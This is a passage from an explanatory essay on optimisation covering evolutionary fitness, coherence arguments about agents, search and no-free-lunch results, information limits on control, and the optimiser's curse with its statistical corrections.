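The propensity account also needs to specify what a fitter organism is disposed to do. Defining this as having more offspring on average can mislead, because a small chance of rapid growth can produce a high average. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, imagines a population of 10 that each year has an even chance of tripling or dying out. After three years it has one chance in eight of having 270 members, and otherwise it has none. Its average size is therefore 33.75, which is growth of 50% a year, although it has probably died out. A rival population that stays at 10 has a lower average but will be larger seven times out of eight.

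Variation matters even when no population dies out. In an example of Brandon's, one type of organism has two offspring every year, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two. Over ten generations, the steady type multiplies by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the alternating type by 3⁵, or 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the steady type, which is the figure after nine generations.)

Sober points out that fitness can depend on the size of the population even when its members have no effect on each other. Suppose two cows always have two calves each, and two cows of a second type each have either one calf or three, with equal probability. The parents then die. Both types have the same number of calves on average, but the second type's share of the herd falls on average from 50% to about 48%. In a herd of thousands, its share would hardly change. Fitness is therefore not simply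 a disposition that each animal has by itself.

Pence and Ramsey try to deal with these cases by following every possible line of descent from an organism into the indefinite future. They define its fitness as:

F = exp( limit of (1/t) × E[ln φ(t)] as t grows )

φ(t) is the number of descendants after t generations, and E is the average over the possible lines. F is roughly the factor by which a typical line grows per generation. Brandon's steady type has an F of 2, and his alternating type has an F of √3, or about 1.73. If each organism in a line always leaves one offspring, F is 1. If each has an even chance of leaving none or two, the line will eventually die out, and F is 0. However, the limit doesn't always exist, so Pence and Ramsey have to exclude populations whose numbers change chaotically.

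The same choice arises for any optimised system whose results depend on chance. A system disposed to do better may do better on average, do better in most cases, or grow faster in the long run. Sober's example shows that different systems can do best on each of these measures.

### Inferring success from a history of improvement

To predict that a system will do well without arguing in a circle, one needs evidence other than the result being predicted. A history of improvement can provide it, through an argument with four premises:

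1. The candidates differed in ways that affected their scores.
2. The process kept the better candidates because of those differences.
3. The measure and conditions it used resemble those that apply now.
4. The system's rivals have had less of this treatment.

The conclusion is that the system will probably do better than its rivals.

The candidates may not differ in any way that matters. If all five parcels go to the same office block, the 120 possible orders give rounds of the same length, so the dispatcher gains nothing by swapping stops. The candidates may also differ only slightly. If the firm lets her swap only the last two stops, she has just two rounds to choose from, and both may be bad.

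A process can also fail to keep the better candidates because its test doesn't reliably identify them. Suppose one round takes 118 minutes on average and another takes 120, but traffic makes each round's time vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the dispatcher times each round once and keeps the quicker one, she will choose correctly only about 56% of the time. If she times each round on 100 days and compares the averages, she will choose correctly about 92% of the time. Until we know how she tested the rounds, her choice is weak evidence that she kept the better one.

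The lottery meets the first two conditions but not the third. Tickets have different numbers, and the draw picks out those that match. But the next draw will have different winning numbers, so last week's winning ticket has no advantage. Resemblance can also fail because the measure changes, for example when a firm shortens its drivers' rounds and then has to pay them by the hour.

An optimised system may not do better than its rivals if they have been optimised too. If every delivery firm hires an equally good dispatcher, all their rounds get shorter but no firm gains an advantage. Even rivals that have been optimised less may have started from a better position, like the driver who knows the town. The fourth premise therefore needs the further condition that the improvement was larger than any head start the rivals had.

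Even if all these conditions hold, the conclusion applies only to the objective that the process improved. A dispatcher who costs £100 a day and saves £5 of fuel shortens the firm's rounds but lowers its profits.

### Whether enough optimisation removes visible waste

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that people should not expect to catch highly optimised agents in obvious waste or inconsistency. If an agent follows a dominated strategy, some alternative would leave it better off whatever happens, and strong enough optimisation should find that alternative.

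In one of his examples, an agent's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, and the agent spends $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley. His other example comes from the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million.

No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). Dividing both sides by ten shows that a 10% chance of $1 million must be better than a 9% chance of $5 million.

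Yudkowsky then shows how someone with both preferences can lose money. Suppose a switch is set to the 10% chance of $1 million, and she pays a cent to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice decide the result, and there is a one in ten chance that she can still win after the first roll. If she can, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another cent to move the switch back, and is two cents poorer than if she had never touched it.

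An agent or its programmers might notice that it is wasting money in this way. Training could also reinforce less wasteful behaviour, and natural selection could favour it. Yudkowsky points out that any of these can happen as long as the waste shows up as a loss, even if nobody knows decision theory or objects to irrationality.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect even a highly optimised agent to be perfectly consistent, because that would take too much computation. For example, the probability that two statements are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is. But an agent might give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it, because the lemma made the theorem seem more plausible. He makes the more modest claim that people won't be able to predict any particular large inconsistency in advance. If they could,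 so could the agent, and it would have reason to fix any inconsistency that did noticeable damage.

This is a special case of the argument from a history of improvement, and it can fail in similar ways. Arbital lists several exceptions. A particular kind of optimisation might fail to remove some inconsistency, although the agent would also have to leave it in place when improving itself. An inconsistency that does the agent no harm might remain because there is no reason to remove it. There might also be an undiscovered, better alternative to probability theory and decision theory.

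A process may also be unable to reach a possible gain, as was probably the case with the genetic code. Yudkowsky himself notes that experimenters can easily get people to state circular preferences, especially when they mix the relevant questions with others. Natural selection has had a long time to remove this weakness but hasn't, presumably because few of our ancestors lost much by it.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further, arguing that neither humans nor other animals consistently pursue a fixed goal in the way these arguments suggest. Yudkowsky could answer that animals haven't been optimised enough. But if any visible inconsistency shows that an agent hasn't been optimised enough, then sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent by definition, and we learn nothing about which agents will appear coherent.

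To avoid this, we need an independent reason to think an agent has been heavily optimised. Yudkowsky gives two in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*. The practical ways to make a very capable agent tend to involve strong and general optimisation, and such an agent would probably optimise itself further. He accepts that someone might instead produce a very capable agent by running known algorithms with enormous computing power, and then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents.

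This exception puzzled Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths, are often highly optimised already. His confusion seems reasonable. Years of work have made Dijkstra's algorithm efficient at one task, but Yudkowsky seems to mean optimisation pressure on an agent's behaviour across many tasks. Without a way to measure that pressure, it is hard to say how much would be sufficient.

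### Whether any behaviour is inconsistent

Shah's main objection is that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Since not all behaviour is directed at a goal, he concludes that maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound, but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

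The utility function is easy to construct because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, it only has to rate the agent's actual history above every other possible history. The taxi passenger, for example, could simply like riding in circles. *Defining optimization* likens constructing a utility function this way to choosing a target after the event.

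Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, considers whether requiring preferences to be about the state of the world at a single moment, rather than a whole course of events, would avoid this. The taxi loop would then look inconsistent, because the passenger pays to return to a state she was already in. But the requirement would also exclude ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may contain no record of whether someone read it in the other years.

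Ngo adds that nobody returns to exactly the same state. After the taxi ride the passenger is older, remembers the journey and may be sunburnt. We can call her preferences inconsistent only if we decide that these differences don't matter, and that decision doesn't follow from any theorem in decision theory.

A commenter suggested treating two courses of events as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world is likely to favour one over the other. One could then no longer explain an agent's random twitching by claiming that it valued that exact sequence of twitches above all others, since nothing that might have shaped the agent would favour one sequence over another. Ngo answered that this relies on facts about what the makers of agents want, so the coherence theorems contribute little to the argument.

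This weakens Yudkowsky's claim less than it may seem to, because programmers who have to pay for the taxis will want to stop the loop whether or not some utility function could justify it. But it does make the claim a prediction about what optimisation processes reward, which mathematics alone can't establish. Grace (2021) defends a weaker position of this kind against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The word "force" in her title leaves open how strong the push towards pursuing goals is and what might oppose it.

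Shah also agreed that a utility function is informative if it has to fit everything an agent would do in other circumstances, as well as what it did. For example, one could ask whether the taxi passenger would still go round in a circle if the fares doubled.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorems show that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. As he sets it out, the usual argument combines such theorems with the premise that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and concludes that these agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

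His objection depends on agents whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose a woman can't rank a violin against a boat, and still can't when £10 is added to the violin. She would rather have the violin with £10 than without it. No utility function represents these preferences, because the boat's utility would have to equal the violin's both with and without the money. If she swaps the violin and £10 for the boat, and then the boat for the violin, she has lost £10. But she can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse. She would then keep the boat without ever having to decide whether she prefers it to the violin.

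One commenter challenged Thornley to describe a realistic case in which a highly capable and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. The request is fair because avoiding losses in this way requires memory and a suitable rule, and it might be simpler for an optimisation process to produce a complete ranking. But this again concerns what such processes tend to produce.

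## How search and information produce better outcomes

The simplest way to optimise something is to generate candidates at random and keep the best. This requires no understanding of the problem, so it is a useful baseline for judging other methods, provided the score used to compare candidates is accurate.

Suppose we draw N candidates from the baseline and no two have the same score. If we draw one more, each of the N + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the best, so the new one beats all the others with probability 1/(N + 1). On average, then, a new draw has a one in ten chance of beating the best of 9 candidates and a one in 1,000 chance of beating the best of 999.

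Halving that probability adds one bit of optimisation power and about doubles the number of candidates to try, so finding a b-bit outcome takes roughly 2ᵇ tries. The van's 38-kilometre round, for example, scores 5.9 bits, and finding it by picking rounds at random would take 60 tries on average. A 20-bit outcome takes about a million tries, and a 100-bit outcome about 10³⁰.

The table shows the average result of keeping the best candidate. The last column applies if scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

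| Candidates | Average optimisation power | Average score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits | The mean |
| 10 | 4.2 bits | 1.54 standard deviations above the mean |
| 100 | 7.5 bits | 2.51 above |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits | 3.24 above |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits | 4.86 above |

The first ten candidates give a gain of 1.54 standard deviations. Going from a thousand to a million adds only 1.62, although it adds ten bits.

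The gain from a given number of bits depends on how the scores are distributed. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten candidates averages 0.91, so further search can raise that average by at most 0.09. If scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3 times the average score, however many have already been examined.

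*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar pattern in the search for good plans. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of components per plan. With 100 components to choose from, allowing one more component in a plan makes the search about 100 times longer. If each extra component brings the same gain, and good plans are about equally common at every size, the total gain grows only with the logarithm of the time spent searching. The essay notes that this result depends on gains being roughly uniform across plan sizes, and that they may not be.

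### Keeping partial successes

Random search becomes impractical when many things have to be right at once. In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible lines, or about 10⁴⁰, and picking out this one takes 133 bits of information. A machine that tried a trillion random lines a second would need about 4 × 10²⁰ years on average to find it.

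Dawkins wrote a program that made altered copies of a random line of text, kept the copy closest to a target line, and repeated the process with that copy. It reached the target within a few dozen generations.

The number of tries needed is easy to calculate for a simpler version, which changes one randomly chosen character at a time and keeps the change unless it reduces the number of characters that match the target. If k characters are wrong, it picks one of them with probability k/28 and then the right replacement with probability 1/27. On average, the first correction takes about 28 tries, the last takes 756, and the whole line takes about 2,900.

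Cumulative selection needs far fewer tries than blind search because it finds the 133 bits in 28 steps of 4.75 bits, one for each character. Guessing one character correctly takes 27 tries on average. Blind search has to get all 28 right in the same try, which takes an average of 27^28 tries. Cumulative selection keeps each correct character, so the tries needed for each one are added together rather than multiplied.

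Step-by-step search works only if partial successes score better than failures. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, but a burglar who hears a click at each correct digit needs at most 40 tries. Without the clicks, he can't tell from a failed combination which digits were right. Dawkins's program would do no better than blind search if it scored the complete line 1 and every other line 0.

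The steps also have to lead to the target without making the result worse along the way. About a fifth of Novozhilov and colleagues' runs, for example, stopped at a genetic code no better than the natural one because no single swap would have improved it. Simulated annealing can get past such points by accepting a worse candidate, but the search then takes longer.

Dawkins acknowledged that evolution, unlike his program, has no distant target to compare organisms with. His example shows how much partial credit can shorten a search, but not whether a real problem allows partial credit.

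### How much better than blind search

Optimisation power doesn't take account of the cost of a search, which was Tyler's complaint. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure of the cost saved:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of a blind search ÷ expected cost of the system's own search)

A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each further unit means it needs a tenth as much search. One unit equals 3.32 bits. If blind search means independent random guesses, a system that achieves b bits in n tries saves b − log₂ n bits. The simple version of Dawkins's program saves about 122 of its 133 bits, which gives a K of about 37.

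The first biological example is an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. This takes an estimated 100 seconds, compared with an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 for wandering at random. Following the signal is therefore 150 to 200 times faster, which gives a K (the base-10 logarithm of that ratio) of 2.18 to 2.30. Another standard formula for random wandering halves the estimated wandering time and lowers K by 0.3.

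K also depends on the distance travelled. Random wandering takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, but steady movement takes only twice as long. The same amoeba would therefore get a higher K for a longer journey, without being any better at following the signal.

The second example is a flatworm that regrows its head. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most of these worms within three days. By day 37, worms left in the solution have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing a particular ten of them, so there are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tested a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 2 × 10²⁰ years to test them all. This gives the worm a K of about 21.

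Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative because the true search space is probably larger. But it assumes that only one combination works and that the blind search tries every other combination first. Nobody knows how many combinations would work, but if one in a billion did, K would fall to about 2.5.

The assumption that the cells must change all ten genes at once matters just as much. If each change helped a little by itself, and cells could keep the changes that helped, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 single changes in one 30-hour round. The worms had time for about 30 such rounds. The figure of 21 may therefore mostly reflect how badly blind search performs when it can't build on partial success. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as the model of blind search behind it, and they argue that one advantage of using K is that people have to state that model.

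They also present K as additive across the independent stages of a search. This holds if the savings multiply, as they do when a blind search must get every stage right in the same try. But an amoeba that makes two journeys one after the other, each 150 times faster than chance, is still only 150 times faster overall, so the K values of the two journeys don't add.

### No free lunch

Since cumulative selection works only on suitable problems, one might hope to find a search method that works well on all of them. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that this is impossible in a precise sense. If we average over every possible objective function, all search methods perform equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the result in terms of a sum:

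Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) over all functions f is the same for every search method A

Here m is the number of points the method has tested, and Φ is any measure of performance based on the values it found at those points.

For example, three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. We want to find a 1 and can open two boxes. One plan is to open the first two. This fails only if both contain 0, which happens in two of the eight arrangements, so it succeeds in the other six.

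A more flexible plan is to open the first box, then the second if the first contains a 1 or the third if it contains a 0. This plan succeeds when only the third box contains a 1 and fails when only the second does, while the first plan does the reverse. It therefore also succeeds in six of the eight arrangements, as does every other plan that opens two different boxes. Whatever the first box contains, each of the others contains a 1 in half of the remaining arrangements, so the first result doesn't help in choosing which box to open next.

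Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible functions, a method that climbs away from low values finds them just as well as one that descends towards them. The descending method does better on some functions and worse on others, and these differences cancel out.

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that there are finitely many points and values, that methods never test the same point twice (or that repeats don't count), and that every function gets equal weight. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the result fails for functions defined on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases with little practical importance.

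Equal weighting is the assumption that matters most for ordinary problems. If some functions are more likely than others, a method's expected performance is its average over all the functions, with each weighted by its probability. A method therefore does well if it suits the functions that are likely to occur. For example, suppose exactly one of three boxes contains a 1, and it is equally likely to be the first or the third. Opening those two boxes always finds it, while opening the first two finds it only half the time.

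Unequal probabilities don't always help. If exactly one box contains a 1 and it is equally likely to be any of them, every plan succeeds two times out of three. All methods perform equally well whenever shuffling the points leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions for this equality and concludes that we can't expect real problems to meet them. With three boxes, there are 255 sets of possible arrangements. If each arrangement in a set is equally likely, all plans are equally good for only 15 of those sets.

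The dispatcher's swaps are useful because swapping two stops leaves much of the round unchanged, so rounds close to a good one tend to be good as well. If someone randomly assigned the 120 lengths to the 120 orders, her swaps would work no better than picking new orders at random. Wolpert makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, the general version of her task. Decades of research have presumably produced methods that suit the cases researchers care about.

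He also warns that a common reply to the theorem, that real problems aren't uniformly distributed, doesn't by itself show which method suits them. If we average over all possible probability distributions instead of all functions, the methods again perform equally well.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a method by its track record. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design search methods. Smith's methods have usually beaten Jones's so far. Without an assumption about which worlds are likely, we can't infer that Smith's will keep winning, because there are as many possible worlds in which the order reverses as in which it holds. The argument from a history of improvement assumes that present conditions resemble earlier ones, and the theorem implies that no mathematical result about search can replace that assumption.

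The theorem seems less alarming given that, in most of the worlds it counts, past observations are no guide to what comes next, so no method could learn from experience. Wolpert observes that hardly any scientist would choose the theory that did worst on new data, and that nobody disputes the assumption behind this practice, although nobody has managed to state it mathematically. He also suggests that, when two methods have equal average performance, the first might sometimes beat the second by a wide margin and only ever lose to it narrowly. Someone who wanted to avoid large losses would then have a reason to prefer the first.

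### Having enough responses

A controller's success depends on how much it knows about disturbances and how many ways it can respond to them, because it can't try out candidates and keep the best.

In 1956, Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, published his law of requisite variety, which concerns the number of responses a system can make. Suppose the weather can lower a room's temperature by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, which makes eight cases. A heater has four settings, which raise the temperature by 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. At best, it can limit the room to two temperatures, the intended one and one degree below it.

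No choice of four settings could do better. At any one setting, different weather produces a different temperature, so each final temperature can result from at most four kinds of weather, one for each setting. Eight kinds of weather therefore lead to at least two temperatures. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A controller with N different responses can reduce the variety of disturbances by at most log₂ N bits. A heater with four settings (two bits) facing eight kinds of weather (three bits) therefore leaves at least one bit of variety in the room's temperature. Eight suitable settings would keep the temperature constant.

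The law applies only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same. Thick walls might keep the room at the same temperature in several kinds of weather without the heater. Likewise, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom without any responses.

Even with enough possible responses, the heater needs to be on the right setting. Ashby and Roger Conant later studied regulators that observe a system before responding to it, which led to their "good regulator" theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this to regulators that have imperfect knowledge of their surroundings.

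### What observation adds

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can help a controller remove uncertainty:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

ΔH(closed) is how much a controller lowers the system's entropy when it observes the system. ΔH(open) is the most a controller can lower that entropy without observing the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other.

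Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it looks first and flips the bit only if it is 1, the bit always ends up as 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time gives the controller 0.531 bits of information. The controller then leaves the bit at 1 in 10% of cases, so 0.469 bits of entropy remain. It has removed 0.531 bits, which again equals the limit.

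Touchette and Lloyd also proved that a controller that can't observe the system gains nothing by acting at random. If the hidden bit is 0 in 90% of cases, its entropy stays at 0.469 bits when the controller leaves it alone, but rises to 1 bit when the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it.

Some systems need constant observation because uncertainty about their state grows by itself. Suppose that small differences in a chaotic system's position double at each step, whatever the controller does. To keep the position within a one-centimetre range, the controller must gain at least one bit of information per step, by measuring which half of that range the system is in. With less information, the uncertainty grows faster than the controller can reduce it.

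One bit of observation can let a controller remove more than one extra bit of entropy, so the theorem's common summary, "one bit of observation is worth at most one bit of control", can mislead. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four slots, two in a left tray and two in a right tray. A controller can tip one tray, and if the ball is there, it falls into a bin. Tipping a tray blindly lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. If the controller first learns which tray the ball is in, which is one bit of information, it can always get the ball into the bin, leaving no entropy and increasing the reduction from 0.5 bits to 2.

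The theorem still holds, because ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. If the ball were certain to be in the left tray, tipping that tray would remove one bit without any observation. The limit is therefore 1 + 1, or 2 bits. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later and fuller treatment, explains why the starting distribution alone isn't enough to calculate ΔH(open). Observing a system changes what the controller knows about it, and the controller's actions may work much better given that knowledge.

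The theorem can also be used in reverse. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the result, points out that if a policy lowers entropy by more than ΔH(open), the mutual information between its actions and the environment must be at least as large as the difference. This conclusion is much weaker than the one Richens and his colleagues reached about world models, but it requires fewer assumptions about the agent. Having information doesn't guarantee a reduction in entropy, since a controller could read the hidden bit perfectly and then do nothing.

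Lowering entropy also doesn't improve anything by itself, since a controller could set the hidden bit to the wrong value every time. Touchette and Lloyd treat limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control but accept that control involves more than that.

### What one observed bit can unlock

Observed bits can also differ greatly in value. Suppose a machine hides a random string of five bits and a player guesses it. If the guess is right, the string resets to 00000. Otherwise it stays the same. The player wants to leave as little uncertainty as possible about the final string, and may see some of the hidden bits before guessing.

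| Hidden bits seen | Entropy left by the best guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits |
| 1 | 4.85 bits |
| 2 | 4.64 bits |
| 3 | 4.11 bits |
| 4 | 2.83 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits |

The first observed bit removes less than a tenth of a bit of entropy, while the last removes 2.83 bits. Like the burglar with a lock that doesn't click, the player can't use most of the information until the string is nearly complete.

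In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, Wentworth asked how much optimisation observation can add. He measured optimisation differently from Touchette and Lloyd. In his setup, a system receives a random goal, observes something about its surroundings and acts. The amount of optimisation is the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal by seeing only the outcome. A system that can reliably steer to any of eight outcomes, whichever its goal requires, therefore achieves three bits. Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits could add at most n bits of optimisation.

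The example of a hidden bit that a controller may flip fits the conjecture. Without looking at the bit, the controller can't change the odds of the outcome, so an onlooker learns nothing about its goal. After looking, it can produce whichever value its goal requires, so observing one bit adds one bit of optimisation.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. A machine accepts a million-bit message and a guess at a random 50-bit password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right, and 0 otherwise. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so it achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimisation on average, while a system that has observed the password achieves a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds a million bits of optimisation, so the conjecture is false.

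A single bit of information can also add many bits of optimisation. Suppose the machine takes a 101-bit number and passes it on only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. A system that can't see the hidden bit fails half the time and achieves about 50 bits on average. One that can see it always gets the last digit right and chooses the other 100 freely, so it achieves 100 bits.

Wentworth suspected that each observed bit could roughly double the amount of optimisation, and a guessing argument supports this. A system that can't see a fair hidden bit can guess it and act on the guess, which will be right half the time. An onlooker who knew which guesses were right would learn at least half as much about the goal from the outcomes as if the system had seen the bit. Without knowing which were right, the onlooker learns at most one bit less. So if a system can achieve B bits without observing,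 one observed bit allows it to achieve at most 2B + 2. The extra 2 allows for cases like the flipped bit, where B is zero and doubling it would give nothing. For k observed bits, the limit is 2ᵏ × B plus about k + 1.4.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because they measure how much uncertainty remains about a system's state, whereas Wentworth measures how many different outcomes a system can choose between. The password in Wentworth's example is valuable only because someone has already built and locked a machine that can turn a million-bit message into an outcome. Someone who knew the password but not that the machine existed couldn't use it. The example shows how much observation can matter when there are such locks, but it doesn't show that most observed bits are worth so much.

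### Where the uncertainty goes

Touchette and Lloyd treat the controlled system, the controller and the environment together as a closed system whose total entropy can't fall. If the controller lowers the controlled system's entropy without observing it, the combined entropy of the controller and the environment must therefore rise by at least as much.

A controller can make sure that a switch in an unknown position ends up on in two ways. It can force the switch on without looking, as in Yudkowsky's example, which releases at least one bit of entropy as heat. Or it can look first and flip the switch only if it is off. This need not release any heat, but it moves the bit into the controller's memory, because the record of how the controller found the switch is as uncertain as the switch used to be.

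The controller can repeat this until its memory is full, and then it has to erase something. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a random bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Touchette and Lloyd compare a controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The demon seems to create order without adding disorder elsewhere, but only if one ignores what it has to remember. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that physicists have since derived similar limits for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback.

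For a single choice, this energy is negligible. Fixing all 133 bits of Dawkins's line requires less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules. But a search also has to erase its failed attempts. Even a perfectly efficient machine that guessed blindly and erased each failure before trying again would release about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in seven hours. The version that keeps its partial successes would need less than 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

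## When the optimised system does worse

Choosing the candidate with the highest score works well when the scores are accurate. But scores are usually estimates, and the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Someone who always chooses the highest estimate will therefore tend to get less than they expected, even if each estimate is right on average before anyone chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

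### The optimiser's curse

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own true value. For the best option this excess averages zero, so for the chosen option it averages zero or more.

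If three options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten equally good options, the figure is 1.54. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best one then wins more often on merit. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If every estimate depends on the same forecast of fuel prices, a bad forecast moves them all together and favours none of the options.

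Suppose a firm is comparing ten sites for a new depot. The sites' true annual savings have a standard deviation of £100,000, as do the errors in the firm's estimates. The errors are independent of the true savings, so the variances add, and the estimates have a standard deviation of about £141,000. The best of ten again averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is £218,000. True savings and errors vary equally, so on average half of this is error, and the chosen site's true savings are £109,000 above the mean.

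The firm still gains from the comparison. A site picked at random would have no advantage on average, and even perfect estimates would have led to a site worth only £154,000 more than a typical one. But if the winning site costs £150,000 a year more to rent, the firm expects to be £68,000 better off than with a typical site and ends up £41,000 worse off. The reason for expecting optimised systems to do well holds only if the measure used in choosing still applies afterwards, and here part of the winner's score was luck that won't recur.

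### Correcting the estimates

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move noisy estimates further. If true values vary around a known average with standard deviation τ, and an estimate's error has standard deviation s, Bayes' rule gives:

corrected estimate = average + b × (estimate − average), where b = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

For the depot sites, b is one half, so the winner's estimated advantage falls from £218,000 to £109,000, which is right on average. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same rule to the measured gains of winning prompts for a language model. The noise in those measurements was larger than the spread of true effects, so the correction moved the estimates more than halfway to the average.

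The correction doesn't change which site wins, because it shrinks all ten estimates by the same proportion. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. The firm's regret averages £45,000 with or without the correction. In their simulated experiments, no correction method was best for every purpose, but choosing by the uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret.

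The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label and holds 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but each of their labels adds the roll of one 20-sided die to the true count and subtracts the roll of another. In the commenter's trial, these nine labels ranged from 36 to 60, so someone who trusted the labels would have taken the box marked 60 and found 45 coins.

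At least one of the nine noisy labels will exceed 50 about 94% of the time. Taking the box with the highest label therefore yields 45.3 coins on average, slightly less than the 45.5 from picking a box at random. Optimising does worse here because it selects boxes with noisy labels instead of full boxes.

Other commenters asked where the average and spread of the true values come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction works fully only if the assumed average and spread match reality. If the firm assumes that the sites' true savings have a spread of £200,000 when the real spread is £100,000, it will correct the winner's advantage only to £174,000, which is £65,000 too high. The firm can estimate the spread from the data by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates, but ten sites give only a rough figure. Mudd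 (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a more elaborate version of the correction did well in tests at Meta even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

A firm can avoid these assumptions by choosing the site with one half of its data and estimating the savings with the other half. Luck in the first half then has no effect on the estimate. But the choice gets worse, because halving the data doubles the variance of the errors. The chosen site's true advantage falls from £109,000 to £89,000 on average, so the firm loses £20,000 a year in exchange for an unbiased estimate. Berman and colleagues point out a related problem for a firm deciding whether to replace something that already works. Correcting the estimate can make it so much less precise that the firm can't be confident the replacement is better, and it may turn down a real improvement.

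Overestimates can also build on one another. In Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error, a program estimates the value of each action partly from the highest estimate among the actions that could follow it. That highest estimate tends to be too high, which makes the estimate for the earlier action too high as well. Hado van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value.

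### Portfolios that should have been optimal

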